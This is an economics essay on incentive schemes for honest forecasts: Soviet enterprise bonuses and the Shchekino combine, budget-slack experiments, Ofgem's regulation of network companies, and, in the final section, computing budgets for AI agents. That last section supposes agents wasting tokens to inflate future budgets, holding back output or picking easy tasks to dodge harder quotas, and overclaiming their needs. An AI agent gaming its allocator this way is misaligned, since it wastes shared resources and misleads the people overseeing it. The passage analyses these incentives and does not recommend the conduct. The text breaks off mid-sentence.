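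The Soviet Union had about 43,000 enterprises and production associations at the end of 1979, so more than 15 percent were behind plan after eleven months of that year. The article attributed the improvement in December to ministries lowering the targets. A year-end rush to finish work, or false reporting, could also explain part of it.

December cuts to the plan weaken the 1971 formula by removing the penalty for promising too much. If the director of the lathe factory plans for 130 lathes and makes 120, his bonus should fall from the planned 80,000 rubles to 67,000. If the ministry lowers his plan to 120 in December and reduces the planned bonus to match, he receives 70,000, the same as if he had honestly planned for 120 from the start. If the ministry forgets to reduce the planned bonus, he receives 80,000, which is 10,000 more than an honest plan would have earned him.

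Managers could also offset penalties with other bonuses. Kushnirsky counted about 30 special bonus funds for various achievements. He cites a 1974 article in the Gosplan journal *Planovoe Khoziaistvo* arguing that fining managers for missing their plans did not work because they made up the loss from other bonuses. The true penalty was therefore sometimes smaller than γ, although a manager who was reprimanded or dismissed lost much more.

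It is harder to establish how far Party officials pushed directors to "volunteer" higher plans, but Kushnirsky gives better evidence of similar pressure on the planners themselves. Party leaders believed that a demanding plan would force managers to use their reserves, an effect officials called "mobilizing". Kushnirsky's own team forecast that Ukrainian agriculture would grow by at most 16 to 18 percent in 1976–1980, but the figure in the draft plan was 25 percent. A senior planner told him that even if the forecast was right, nobody could accept such low growth. The head of light industry at the Ukrainian Gosplan lost his job after refusing to raise a projection of 20 percent, though Kushnirsky thinks earlier failures may also have counted against him. If planners could not safely submit an honest low forecast, the directors below them probably could not either.

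### The Shchekino chemical combine

The best-documented test of a Soviet promise to keep targets unchanged took place at a chemical combine, or group of plants, in Shchekino, in the Tula region. It concerned workers rather than forecasts and did not use the 1971 formula, but it gave the combine a reason to reveal hidden reserves, and its history shows what happened to those reserves afterwards.

In the spring of 1967, the Shchekino combine's personnel managers asked their ministry for 400 more workers. By October the combine had agreed to release 1,000 of its roughly 8,000 staff by the end of 1970. In return, its total wage fund and plan targets were to stay fixed until then (Arnot 1985, *The Shchekino Experiment*). It could use the wages it saved to pay the remaining staff up to 30 percent more if they took on extra work.

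A hypothetical plant has 1,000 workers who each earn 100 rubles a month. If it releases 100 of them and keeps its monthly wage fund of 100,000 rubles, the other 900 can earn about 111 rubles each. If the ministry then takes back the 10,000 rubles saved, the remaining workers do more work for their original 100 rubles, and the plant has lost its spare workers. The arrangement therefore makes sense for the plant only if it trusts the ministry to let it keep the savings.

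Shchekino released workers quickly, mostly by combining jobs, giving each worker more machines to look after and setting stricter work norms. Many of those released had worked in maintenance, loading and other support jobs. Output doubled between 1966 and the end of 1970, and output per worker rose by 140 percent, but part of the increase came from new equipment. Eight other plants adopted the method in 1968. At most plants in the group, sales rose no faster than already planned, but the plants reached those sales with about 13 percent fewer staff on average. This is better evidence than Shchekino's output growth that Soviet enterprises were hiding spare workers.

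Higher pay may explain less of this success than the experiment's designers believed. By the start of 1969, only a little over a third of Shchekino's staff received the supplement, which averaged 10 to 12 rubles a month, or about 9 percent of the average wage. The combine had paid out little more than 40 percent of the wages it had saved. Arnot thinks people worked harder mainly because they feared being released. This is plausible, since released workers would also have lost access to the combine's clinics and nurseries, but he infers the effect of fear from the results instead of measuring it.

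The terms became much worse in the early 1970s. For 1971–1975 the combine committed to raising productivity by 62 percent, with average wages rising by 23 percent. By 1974 productivity had risen by 34 percent and wages by only 7 percent. In the first half of the decade the authorities "corrected" the wage fund 17 times, and the combine lost 4 million rubles. It also lost the right to carry unspent savings into the next year, and from 1973 it had to plead with the ministry for money to pay the supplements. In 1975, when new basic wage rates came in, it cancelled the supplements of 1,700 workers.

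Planners also based later wage funds on the reduced wage bill, so the ratchet now penalized an enterprise that had economized on labor. They returned to planning from the achieved level and raised Shchekino's output targets as often as those of enterprises outside the experiment, but the combine had fewer spare workers to help it meet its targets.

The release of people had already begun to slow before most of these changes. The table combines figures from several Soviet sources that Arnot collected.

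| Date | Total number of staff released |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1968 | 343 |
| 1 January 1969 | 800 |
| 1 January 1970 | 1,039 |
| 31 December 1970 | 1,175 |
| 31 December 1975 | 1,513 |
| 1978 | 1,570 |
| 1981 | 1,814 |

The combine released about 460 people in 1968, 240 in 1969 and 140 in 1970. Further cuts became harder once it had dismissed the people it could most easily spare, so broken promises cannot explain the whole slowdown. Arnot argues that the method would have become less effective at any one plant even if the authorities had kept to its terms.

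New equipment could have allowed further savings, but the ministry took two years to approve the combine's redevelopment, and builders and suppliers missed their deadlines. In 1976 newly built equipment failed, and one important workshop had to close a month after it opened. Shchekino missed its plan, and its workers lost their supplements and part of their annual bonus. Skilled workers began to leave for nearby plants with better pay or easier work, and the combine, which had earlier cut its surplus workers, became short of labour.

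Other plants had similar experiences. Food plants in the North Caucasus cut 500 staff in two years, but their ministry did not budget enough for wages, and average pay fell. An enterprise in Omsk raised its annual productivity growth from 4 to 8 percent after it adopted the method, and released 2,000 workers although it had been 200 short. In the mid-1970s its ministry ended the arrangement. Productivity then grew by only 12 percent in total over the next five-year plan, and the enterprise again reported labor shortages. This is one of the clearer signs that the terms mattered, although productivity growth was slowing across Soviet industry at the time.

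Ministries had their own reason to dislike the method. If Gosplan demanded extra output in the middle of the year, a ministry could get it more easily from plants with spare workers. A ministry that persuaded all its enterprises to reveal their reserves would have nothing left to meet such demands.

The government tried to revive the method with new rules in January 1977, which let enterprises keep only half of their unspent savings and required them to use staffing norms that often did not exist. After complaints, it issued more generous rules in April 1978 and told ministries to fix wage funds or wages per ruble of output for the whole five-year plan. By 1980 officials had amended the rules seven times. When two journalists pointed out contradictions in a chemical industry ministry document, the minister, Leonid Kostandov, admitted that he did not fully understand it and said that doing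 so required consulting resolutions from five different years.

### The 1979 decree

In July 1979 the government tried again to make five-year plans binding. Annual targets were no longer to fall below the five-year figures, and ministries were to plan wages using long-term norms. Earlier five-year plans had set output targets for enterprises without allotting the materials to meet them. The 1981–1985 plan was to allot about 330 of the most important materials and types of equipment.

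Kushnirsky doubted that this would work. He expected bad harvests, late construction and metal shortages to force changes every year. A rule that annual targets could not be lower than the five-year figures also made no sense if those figures were too high, as they had been throughout the 1970s. The rule would have stopped a director from lowering an unrealistic tentative target, which the 1971 scheme had allowed.

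The decree also changed the basis of the bonus. Basing it on sales had encouraged factories to use expensive materials, because the cost of the materials counted toward sales. Most enterprises now had to measure productivity by net output, which consists mainly of wages and profit. If two machines each sell for 1,000 rubles, but one contains 700 rubles' worth of steel and the other 400, the second adds twice as much to net output. Kushnirsky predicted that enterprises would choose products requiring a lot of labor instead of expensive materials.

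The 1965 reform had cut the number of compulsory targets, but Kushnirsky counted five measures, including profit and deliveries, that affected the bonus fund after 1979. Some industries had others. A director who did badly on one measure could hope to make up for it on another.

Planners continued to even out differences between industries. In 1979 the machine-tool ministry kept 39.1 percent of its profit for its enterprises, while the less profitable power-machinery ministry kept 96 percent. For 1981–1985, every industry was to keep half of any profit above plan, but only a quarter if it exceeded the plan by more than 3 percent. An industry that planned a profit of 100 million rubles and earned 103 million would keep 1.5 million of the excess. If it earned 105 million, it would keep only 1.25 million, assuming the lower rate applied to the whole excess. The rule may have been meant to encourage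 ambitious plans, but it also gave industries a reason to hold profit to 3 percent above plan in a good year.

The 1979 decree made parts of the Shchekino method available to all enterprises. By the end of 1981, 11,710 enterprises with more than 21 million workers were using at least some of it. Productivity at these enterprises grew by 3.4 percent that year, compared with less than 1.5 percent elsewhere. Better-run enterprises may have been more likely to adopt the method, so it probably accounts for only part of the difference. Arnot calculates that fewer than 7 percent of the workers at these enterprises received a supplement in 1982. The supplement averaged about 20 rubles.

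### Longer promises under perestroika

On 1 January 1984 the government began another large experiment, at more than 700 enterprises in five industrial ministries. Lev Voronin, first deputy chairman of Gosplan, described it in an article translated by a US government service, JPRS (1985). The experiment was meant to give enterprises more rights in planning and make them more responsible for their results. But during the experiments of these years, superiors kept sending down detailed orders and allotting materials, so enterprises gained much less independence than the government had announced.

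Mikhail Gorbachev's economic reforms, known as perestroika, went further. A law on state enterprises that took effect in January 1988 allowed them to draw up their own five-year plans, using control figures that were no longer compulsory. Long-term norms would determine how much profit they paid to the state and how much they could use for wages and bonuses. If ministries had kept these norms stable, a good year would no longer have led automatically to worse terms.

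But ministries could still issue compulsory state orders, which at first covered most industrial output, and enterprises still depended on the state for many supplies. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before any enterprise had spent five years under the new law, so the reform was never a full test of a five-year promise.

### Why directors still had reason to hide capacity

The 1971 formula put its three rates in the right order. Its main weakness was that it covered only part of what a director stood to gain or lose. A missed plan could damage his career, a December correction could cancel the penalty, and a high counterplan could lead to a higher target later. Changing α, β or γ slightly would not have solved these problems.

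By 1973, bonuses made up more than a quarter of the earnings of managerial and professional staff, enough for managers to notice. But, as in the lathe factory example, an accurate plan could earn a director barely more than one that was slightly too low. Workers had even less reason to care about the plan's accuracy. According to Granick's figures for 1970, manual workers received about 85 percent of their income from the wage fund, and perhaps only 5 percent of that depended on measures of the enterprise's performance other than gross output.

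Supply problems gave directors a good reason to plan low even if they trusted the planners completely. In 1976 the minister for light industry complained that industry had made only slightly more than half of the 520 types of equipment planned for his factories, and had supplied only 70 percent of the spare parts they needed. A director who promised more cloth could lose his bonus if suppliers failed to deliver. Kushnirsky and Arnot document the shortages well but do not show how much directors lowered their counterplans in response.

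Fear of later targets and fear of late supplies should have produced different patterns. A director who worried mainly about the next five-year plan would have been most open in the first year of the current one and most secretive in the last, while one who worried about deliveries would have been cautious every year. Telling the two apart would require records of individual enterprises' counterplans over a whole five-year plan. Without such records, revised targets remain the best-documented cause of failure, because they appear in Granick's statistics, the December cuts and the history of Shchekino, but supply problems may have mattered just as much.

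There is little sign that plans became more accurate. The number of enterprises behind plan after eleven months rose by more than half between 1977 and 1979. Full-year results are a poor guide, because a plan that a ministry lowered in December to match actual output would look accurate. Planners were still trying to find out what enterprises could produce. In 1980, after more than ten years of research, Gosplan adopted instructions for calculating how demanding a plan was, based on an enterprise's use of capacity, labor productivity, product quality and costs. Planners would have had much less need for this measure if they could have trusted the counterplans.

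## The same formula in laboratories, companies and regulation

Researchers, companies and regulators in market economies have also tried paying people for accurate forecasts. Some of them could keep a promise more easily than a Soviet ministry could. An experimenter can fix the rules for a whole session, and a British regulator has to publish its rules and defend them if someone appeals. If revised targets were the main flaw in the 1971 scheme, truth-inducing pay should work better in these settings.

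### Experiments on budget slack

Accountants use the term budget slack for the gap between what someone expects to achieve and the target he agrees to. A worker who expects to make 50 parts and gets his boss to accept a target of 42 has 8 parts of slack.

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) measured slack in an experiment where people acted as subordinates, helped set their own targets and then did a production task. Some worked under a truth-inducing scheme and others under one that gave them a reason to seek a low target. The researchers also varied whether the superior knew what the subordinate could do.

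Slack was significantly lower under the truth-inducing scheme when the superior did not know how much the worker could produce, but about the same under both schemes when he did. This makes sense because a superior who knows that a worker can make 50 parts can refuse a target of 42 without any formula. The result supports Weitzman's analysis of a single year, but it does not show whether people would stay honest if their answers raised their later targets. In the ratchet experiments described earlier, many people held back for that reason, though they were not paid for forecasts.

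Some of the slack in such experiments may be caution. Waller (1988), in *Slack in participative budgeting*, studied truth-inducing pay and attitudes to risk together. Their effects on reports are hard to separate. In the lathe factory example, the cautious but honest director reported 113 lathes instead of 120, and an experimenter who compared his report with his average output would have counted the missing 7 as slack.

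In another experiment, *Using Budgets for Performance Evaluation*, slack disappeared when superiors used budgets both to allot resources and to judge performance, and subordinates also worked harder and performed better. Under such a system, subordinates have a reason to promise a lot, because they want more resources, and a reason to promise little, because they will be judged against their promises. The experiment shows that these pressures can cancel out. This need not contradict Loeb and Magat's finding that the formula can fail when reports decide who gets the inputs, because the pressures do not cancel out in every case. In the pump example, the extra steel was valuable enough to make plant A's director exaggerate.

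Letting co-workers see one another's budgets and results helped when superiors did not use budgets to allocate resources. A worker who asks for a target of 42 may be embarrassed if a colleague in the same job has accepted 50.

### Sales forecasts and self-chosen goals

Large companies have a version of the Soviet planning calendar. Jensen (2003) describes a budget round that begins in mid-May, when the finance and strategy chiefs work backward from stock analysts' forecasts to a profit target for the whole company. In early June, each division submits a forecast that is easy to meet but not so low that it infuriates the chief executive. The forecasts add up to far less than the target, and the divisions spend the next month explaining why they cannot earn more.

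In 1978 Gonik described how IBM's business in Brazil had tied salespeople's bonuses to their own forecasts. According to *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, this is perhaps the best-known attempt to get salespeople to work hard and report honestly what they know about the market. Like Soviet planners, a company needs that information because it has to decide how much to make and stock before it knows what customers will buy.

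The same study compares Gonik's scheme with a menu of linear contracts, each of which combines a fixed salary with a commission rate. In an invented example, a company offers its salespeople two contracts:

| Monthly sales | Salary of $1,000 plus 10 percent | Salary of $700 plus 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $1,400 | $1,300 |
| $6,000 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $8,000 | $1,800 | $1,900 |

A salesperson who expects to sell $8,000 does best with the second contract, and one who expects to sell $4,000 does best with the first, so the company can infer from their choices roughly how much each expects to sell. But the stronger salesperson gains only $100 by choosing honestly. If he expects the company to respond by offering him worse terms later, costing him more than $100, he will choose the first contract and hide his prospects.

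In the trade magazine Selling Power (2020), a consultant describes a cruder scheme at an American car company. Sales managers chose one of three goals, each with its own reward. They earned the reward only if they reached that goal, and they earned nothing extra for exceeding it. In the consultant's example, the goals depend on the person's average sales over the previous three months.

Suppose the average is 20 cars a month and a manager chooses a goal of 23. If he sells 23, he raises the average for each of the next three months by one car. A 24th car would earn him nothing and raise the average further, so he has reason to save that customer for next month. The consultant was describing his own product, so his account is weak evidence that the scheme worked. But it shows how easily a scheme that lets people choose their own goals can still include a ratchet.

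### Government contracts

A government that buys ships or aircraft has a similar problem, because the contractor usually knows more about the costs. In *Incentives in Government Contracts* (1982), Reichelstein cited economists' work on planning, including the paper by John Bonin mentioned earlier. Ten years later he published an account of German defense contracts.

It is hard for a buyer to get honest forecasts from suppliers when the contract leaves some matters open. *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Procurement* examines a buyer who can use what suppliers revealed in their first bids when the two sides renegotiate. Suppliers who understand this are cautious about what they reveal at the start. In an invented example, a shipyard can build a patrol boat for 80 million euros, but the navy thinks it will cost 100 million. If the yard forecasts 80 million and the navy later orders a second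 boat, the navy can insist on a price close to 80 million. If the yard had forecast 95 million, it might have got close to 95 million. The yard therefore has reason to forecast honestly only if doing so earns it enough on the first boat to make up for a possible loss of 15 million on the second.

### How Ofgem paid for accurate forecasts

The most detailed evidence comes from Britain, where Ofgem regulates the companies that own the gas and electricity networks. Most customers cannot choose a different network, so Ofgem sets each company's revenue for a fixed period, called a price control, based partly on how much it judges the company needs to spend. A company that can run its network for £100 million but persuades Ofgem to allow £120 million keeps part of the difference.

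From 2004 Ofgem used a scheme called the Information Quality Incentive to discourage such exaggeration. The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*, a ruling by the Competition and Markets Authority on an appeal against Ofgem, explains how it worked for the 14 regional companies that distribute electricity. Each company submitted a forecast of its spending, and Ofgem compared this with its own estimate of what an efficient company would need. If Ofgem's estimate is set at 100, the rules were:

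allowance = 75 + 0.25 × forecast

company's share = 60 percent − 0.5 percentage points × (forecast − 100)

company's gain = upfront payment + company's share × (allowance − actual spending)

The upfront payment fell as the forecast rose, and became a penalty if the forecast was too high. Ofgem published the results in a matrix, with a column for each forecast and a row for each level of actual spending. The last column of the next table reproduces the matrix's row for a company that spends exactly 100, and the earlier columns show how to calculate each figure.

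| Forecast | Company's share | Gain or loss against the allowance | Upfront payment | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65 percent | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 95 | 63 percent | −0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 60 percent | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 105 | 58 percent | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 55 percent | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 115 | 53 percent | 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| 120 | 50 percent | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 125 | 48 percent | 3.0 | −2.8 | 0.1 |
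| 130 | 45 percent | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

Without the upfront payment, the company would do best by forecasting 130, because a higher forecast brings a larger allowance. With the payment, it does best by forecasting the 100 it will actually spend. The same holds for other levels of spending, so a company that will spend 110 does best by forecasting 110.

Ofgem's scheme has the same structure as the Soviet formula. Ofgem's estimate corresponds to the tentative target, and the company's forecast to the counterplan. In both schemes, the report changes both a fixed payment and how the actual result counts. If the company raises its forecast from 100 to 105, it gains 0.7 from the larger allowance but loses 0.8 of its upfront payment. If it lowers its forecast to 95, it gains 0.7 in upfront payment but loses 0.8 on the allowance. Either change leaves it 0.1 worse off, just as planning one lathe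 too many or too few cost the director of the lathe factory 300 rubles.

The schemes reward different forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. A Soviet enterprise lost more for each unit below its plan than it gained for each unit above, so the director reported a particular percentile of his forecast. Under Ofgem's rules, each extra pound a company spends after submitting its forecast costs it the same amount, whether its spending is above or below the forecast. A company that does not mind risk therefore does best by reporting its average expected spending. This is more useful to a regulator, who can add several companies' averages to get their expected total spending, a method that may not work with medians.

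As in the Soviet scheme, the reward for an honest forecast was small. Before rounding, a company with an efficient cost of £1 billion lost only about £2.5 million by exaggerating its forecast by 10 percent, and about £600,000 by exaggerating by 5 percent. Its actual spending mattered much more. UK Power Networks forecast spending 13 percent above Ofgem's estimate and received an upfront penalty of about £32 million. It stood to lose £345 million in total if it spent what it had forecast, and to gain £75 million if it spent only what Ofgem had estimated.

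Ofgem also offered a separate reward for good plans. It could "fast-track" a company whose first plan was good enough, giving it an upfront payment of 2.5 percent of its spending, a 70 percent share of any savings and a settlement about eight months early. Under the terms Ofgem first announced, an equally efficient company that just missed the fast track would have received no upfront payment. The other companies argued that this gap might tempt a company to forecast less spending than it needed. They had an interest in saying so, but their argument is supported by the size of the upfront payment, which was ten times the penalty for a 10 percent error in the matrix.

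### Ofgem changes the terms

In March 2013 Ofgem announced that a company whose forecast matched Ofgem's estimate, and which then kept to that forecast, would earn only its cost of capital, the return its investors require. Ofgem would base the estimate on the more efficient companies, so that about four of the 14 would do better than the estimate and earn a reward.

After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem lowered its estimate because it thought they had overstated future input prices and understated the savings from new technology. As a result, all the companies still in the process had forecasts above the estimate. Ofgem then softened the scheme so that a company could forecast 2.9 percent above the estimate and still break even. The change reduced the companies' combined upfront penalty from about £290 million to £3 million.

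British Gas, which pays the network companies to deliver its electricity, appealed to the CMA. It argued that the change could not improve plans that companies had already submitted, and that they would expect leniency for poor forecasts in future. Ofgem replied that it had changed how it estimated costs after seeing the plans, and that if it had also let every reward disappear, companies would have concluded that good information would not be rewarded.

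The change added the same amount, about 1.7 in the table, to the gain from every possible forecast, so it did not affect which forecast paid best. But the CMA accepted that an unexpected change like this can affect whether companies believe the regulator's next rules. Both sides' arguments depend on this effect, and both are plausible. Companies that remember the lower estimate may fear that an honest forecast will be used against them, while those that remember the softer terms may worry less about submitting a poor one.

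The CMA decided that Ofgem was entitled to adjust the scheme but had gone too far. Six of the 14 companies scored well enough for a reward, whereas Ofgem's stated method implied four. The economics consultancy Oxera calculates in *Electricity distribution* that the ruling reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million over the price control period, or less than 0.4 percent.

When Soviet authorities "corrected" the Shchekino combine's wage fund 17 times, the combine could only plead with its ministry. In Britain, Ofgem also changed the terms after it had seen the plans, but it had published its rule, so everyone could see the change, and a customer could get an outside body to reverse part of it. The companies pointed out that Ofgem had also changed the rewards during earlier reviews of the gas and transmission networks.

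### What a longer price control is worth

British network companies also had to consider how their costs would affect later estimates. Their price control lasted eight years, compared with five for a Soviet plan, and a longer period lets a company keep more of what it saves. Suppose a company keeps 60p of each pound it saves, and Ofgem lowers its next estimate by the full pound. Under the matrix above, that reduction costs an honest company about 60p. At 5 percent interest, 60p in eight years' time is worth about 41p today, so the company keeps about 19p of each pound it saves. If Ofgem reset the estimate every year, the company would keep only about 3p.

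A long price control does less to encourage savings near its end. A company that finds a way in the first year to save £10 million a year keeps £6 million a year for eight years. If it makes the same saving in the eighth year, it keeps £6 million only once before Ofgem resets its estimate, so it may do better to wait until Ofgem has settled the new one.

The long period does much less to keep forecasts honest, because companies lose so little by exaggerating. The company with an efficient cost of £1 billion loses £2.5 million if it exaggerates by 10 percent. If the exaggeration leads Ofgem to set its next estimate just over £6 million higher, or about 0.6 percent, the later gain covers the whole loss.

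Comparing companies weakens this link, since Ofgem based its estimate for each company partly on the others' figures. But companies' forecasts also affected Ofgem's estimates within the same review. The companies that had missed the fast track cut their forecasts by a total of £743 million in their revised plans, and Ofgem's own estimate of what they needed fell by £625 million. The companies presented this as evidence that the scheme benefited customers. They could also see from it that if they all forecast lower costs, Ofgem would allow them less.

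### Why Ofgem dropped the scheme

Ofgem explained why it was reconsidering the scheme in workshop slides titled *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018). More than halfway through most of the price controls then in force, companies' forecasts were systematically higher than what they now expected to spend, by 1 to 23 percent across different networks and groups of companies. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could be genuine efficiency, but thought companies might also have submitted forecasts above what they really expected.

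The gaps suggest, but do not prove, that companies lied. An honest forecast should already include the savings a company expects to make, so ordinary efficiency poorly explains why forecasts are nearly always too high. But if wages and materials turned out cheaper than everyone had expected, all the companies would have underspent. Input prices had been hard to predict and were one of the two items in dispute in the appeal.

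The small penalties for inaccurate forecasts are a more convincing sign that the scheme was flawed. Ofgem gave the example of a gas distribution company that could manage on £85 million when Ofgem's estimate was £100 million. If it forecast £105 million instead of £85 million, its reward fell from £12.4 million to £12.1 million. A company might easily give up £300,000 to avoid telling the regulator that it needed £20 million less.

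Ofgem considered a stronger matrix that would have raised the cost of this exaggeration to £2 million. But a stronger matrix has to reduce the company's share of savings more steeply as its forecast rises. Under the proposed version, a company that forecast 20 percent above Ofgem's estimate would have kept only 30 percent of any savings, compared with 50 percent in the electricity matrix. It would have had less reason to cut costs, even if its forecast was high because its network really was expensive to run. Ofgem also worried that a small difference between its own estimate and a company's could lead to a severe penalty.

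Complexity was another problem. Ofgem showed that the rule giving a 25 percent weight to the company's forecast made no difference to the final rewards, because the upfront payment had to cancel its effect. Removing the rule would have left the matrix unchanged and reduced the risk of confusion, since a company that sees its allowance rise with its forecast may wrongly conclude that exaggeration pays.

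Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, used a different scheme with no upfront payment for its 2019 price review. The table gives the terms as Ofgem described them, again with the regulator's estimate set at 100.

| Forecast | Share of savings kept | Share of overspending borne | Gain if spending is 90 | Gain if spending is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 percent | 50 percent | 6.5 | −5.0 |
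| 90 | 60 percent | 50 percent | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| 100 | 50 percent | 50 percent | 5.0 | −5.0 |
| 110 | 40 percent | 60 percent | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| 120 | 35 percent | 65 percent | 3.5 | −6.5 |

This scheme does not reward accuracy, because the lowest forecast is always at least as good for the company as any other. A company that will spend 90 earns more by forecasting 80 than by forecasting 90, and one that will spend 110 loses nothing by forecasting 80. Ofgem described this scheme's purpose as encouraging ambitious forecasts, whereas Ofgem's own scheme was meant to encourage accurate ones.

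A regulator that wants ambitious forecasts still has to convince companies that it will not use the forecasts to cut their allowances, a difficulty Ofgem itself raised. In the table, a company that will spend 90 earns 1.5 more by forecasting 80 instead of 100. If Ofwat responds by lowering its estimate from 100 to 97, the company earns only about 4.6, less than the 5 it would have earned by forecasting 100. Even a small ratchet within a single review can therefore outweigh the reward for an ambitious forecast.

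The trade magazine Utility Week reported in May 2019 that Ofgem planned to drop both the fast track and the Information Quality Incentive. In their place, Ofgem (2019) adopted a rate that depends on how confident it is in its own cost estimates. Its earlier slides illustrate such a rate with a company that has £600 million of costs that Ofgem can check, using past spending or other companies' figures, and £400 million that it cannot. If the company keeps 50 percent of savings on the first part and nothing on the second, its overall share is 30 percent.

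This approach relies less on the company's honesty. The company still gains by overstating costs that Ofgem cannot check, but it keeps less of the money. It also has less reason to reduce those costs, so Ofgem gives up some efficiency on the costs it knows least about. Where Ofgem uses past spending to check a company's costs, a company that saves money now can still expect a lower estimate later.

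Ofgem continued to pay modest rewards for good business plans. In the latest review, according to Oxera (2025), the results ranged from a penalty of 0.118 percentage points of the return on equity to a reward of the same size, and six of the eight companies received a reward. Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending that companies had requested, compared with 84 percent in the previous review.

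If companies had come to expect a cut of about 15 percent, one that needed £100 million would have had a reason to ask for about £118 million. The percentages are not enough to tell whether any company did this, since Ofgem may have cut honest requests. The final figure also followed a good deal of bargaining. It was 11 percentage points higher than the 74 percent Ofgem allowed in its draft decision.

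## Computing power for AI agents: what carries over

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running tests. Each step uses computing power, which companies often measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An organization with many agents has to divide a limited supply of computing power among them, and the person, rule or program that divides it is the allocator. An allocator that sets each agent's next budget using that agent's requests, past use and results faces much the same problem as a Soviet ministry.

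Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. For comparison, the Soviet Union had about 43,000 enterprises and production associations in 1979. Anthropic also measures how it uses its computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* These figures show how much an allocator might have to manage, but not that Anthropic's agents compete for budgets.

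Computing power is scarce enough to be worth competing for. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, according to *Our latest work*, the research institute Epoch AI's list of its publications.

### Three ways to set the next budget

The simplest rule bases budgets on past use. Suppose the allocator gives each agent what it used last month plus 5 percent. An agent with a budget of 100 million tokens finishes its work after using 70 million. If it stops there, its next budget is 73.5 million, which will be too little if next month's work needs 90 million. If it uses the other 30 million on pointless checks, its next budget is 105 million. The rule rewards agents for using tokens they don't need, just as Soviet factories had reason to use up or hide the metal they had saved.

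Some companies apply a mild version of this rule to human staff. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes PMG, an American media agency that limits each employee to $50 of AI use a day. Employees who hit the limit more than once may get a larger budget, or advice on using different models. An employee who wants a larger budget has a reason to hit the limit even if that means wasteful use, though the manager reviewing the case may notice. A fixed limit removes this incentive but doesn't adjust for need. Apple cut its daily limit for staff from $300 to $200 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*.

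The allocator could instead use results. Suppose an agent has to fix 100 software faults a month and fixes 120. If the ratchet coefficient λ is 0.4, its next quota is 108. An agent that benefits from beating its quota therefore has a reason to fix fewer faults than it could. If good results bring a larger budget instead of a harder quota, the agent has a reason to look productive, perhaps by choosing the easiest faults. newmoney's *Η νέα ιεραρχία των εργαζομένων και η μάχη για τα AI budgets* describes companies that use this second kind of rule, giving larger AI budgets to teams they regard as earning revenue.

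An allocator that relies on agents' own claims encourages them to overclaim, as the pump plant did when it exaggerated its productivity to get more steel. Such claims are hard to check. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues that a coding agent may use up to thirty times as many tokens in one run of a task as in another. If a job took 100,000 tokens last time and the agent now asks for 3 million, it may be exaggerating or allowing for a bad run.

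Some software already allocates resources in response to past use. In *RCR-Router* (2025), a small program sets each agent's budget for the next round at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, based on the agent's role, the stage of the work, and recent token use, delays and feedback. The program is trained with rewards for good answers from the group and penalties for token use and delay. If every agent works only toward the same goal, none gains by misleading the program. The ratchet becomes a problem when an agent benefits from getting a larger budget or an easier quota for itself.

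### Why frequent revisions make the ratchet stronger

A Soviet director who discounted the future at 10 percent a year and faced a λ of 0.4 kept 20 percent of the reward for an extra unit, according to the ratchet formula r/(r+λ). Planners revised his target once a year, but a program can revise an AI agent's computing quota every day.

The next table assumes an agent as patient as that director. The third column shows what the agent keeps if the allocator adds 40 percent of any excess to the quota at every revision. The last column gives the λ that would let it keep 20 percent.

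| Time between revisions | r for one period | Share kept if λ = 0.4 | λ that leaves 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 | 20 percent | 0.4 |
| One month | 0.008 | 2 percent | 0.03 |
| One week | 0.0018 | 0.5 percent | 0.007 |
| One day | 0.00026 | 0.07 percent | 0.001 |

With daily revisions, the agent loses nearly the whole reward within a couple of weeks, before discounting makes much difference. An allocator can still revise quotas daily if it makes each change very small. An agent that did not discount the future would keep none of the reward at any positive λ.

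Turnover protected some Soviet directors from the ratchet, and it might protect agents too. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of being shut down each week, it keeps about 12 percent of the reward under weekly revisions, instead of 0.5 percent. But this assumes that nothing after the shutdown matters to the agent. If it is instructed to see a long project through and acts for the project's sake, it may be just as patient as an agent that expects to stay, because its replacement will inherit both the project and the quota.

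### Sellers who learn from a repeat buyer

The closest formal result comes from online advertising. Websites sell advertising space through automated auctions, and often only one advertiser bids, so the website's earnings depend on the minimum price it sets. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) asked whether a seller could learn the right price from a buyer who returns thousands of times and knows that the seller is learning.

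In each round, the seller offers one item at a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller does not know what the item is worth to the buyer. He announces in advance how he will set prices, and the buyer chooses whatever responses earn her the most over all the rounds.

Suppose an item is worth 80 cents to the buyer, and the seller looks for the highest price she will accept by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. He starts at 50 cents, then goes up if she accepts and down if she refuses. If she accepts every price below 80 cents, he offers 50, then 75, and soon settles near 80. Her total gain is about 37 cents, however long they trade. If she refuses the first offer, the seller concludes that the item is worth less than 50 cents to her and never asks for more than that again. She gives up a gain of 30 cents in the first round but gains at least 30 cents in every later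 round, for a total of at least $29.70 over 100 rounds.

Amin and colleagues measured the seller's loss as "strategic regret", the difference between what he earns and what he would have earned by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price. A method succeeds if the average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

The result depends on how patient the buyer is. If a dollar's gain in the next round is worth 90 cents to her now, the rounds are worth 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to about 10. This sum is her horizon, H. For a buyer whose value never changes, Amin and colleagues found a simple method whose regret grows no faster than

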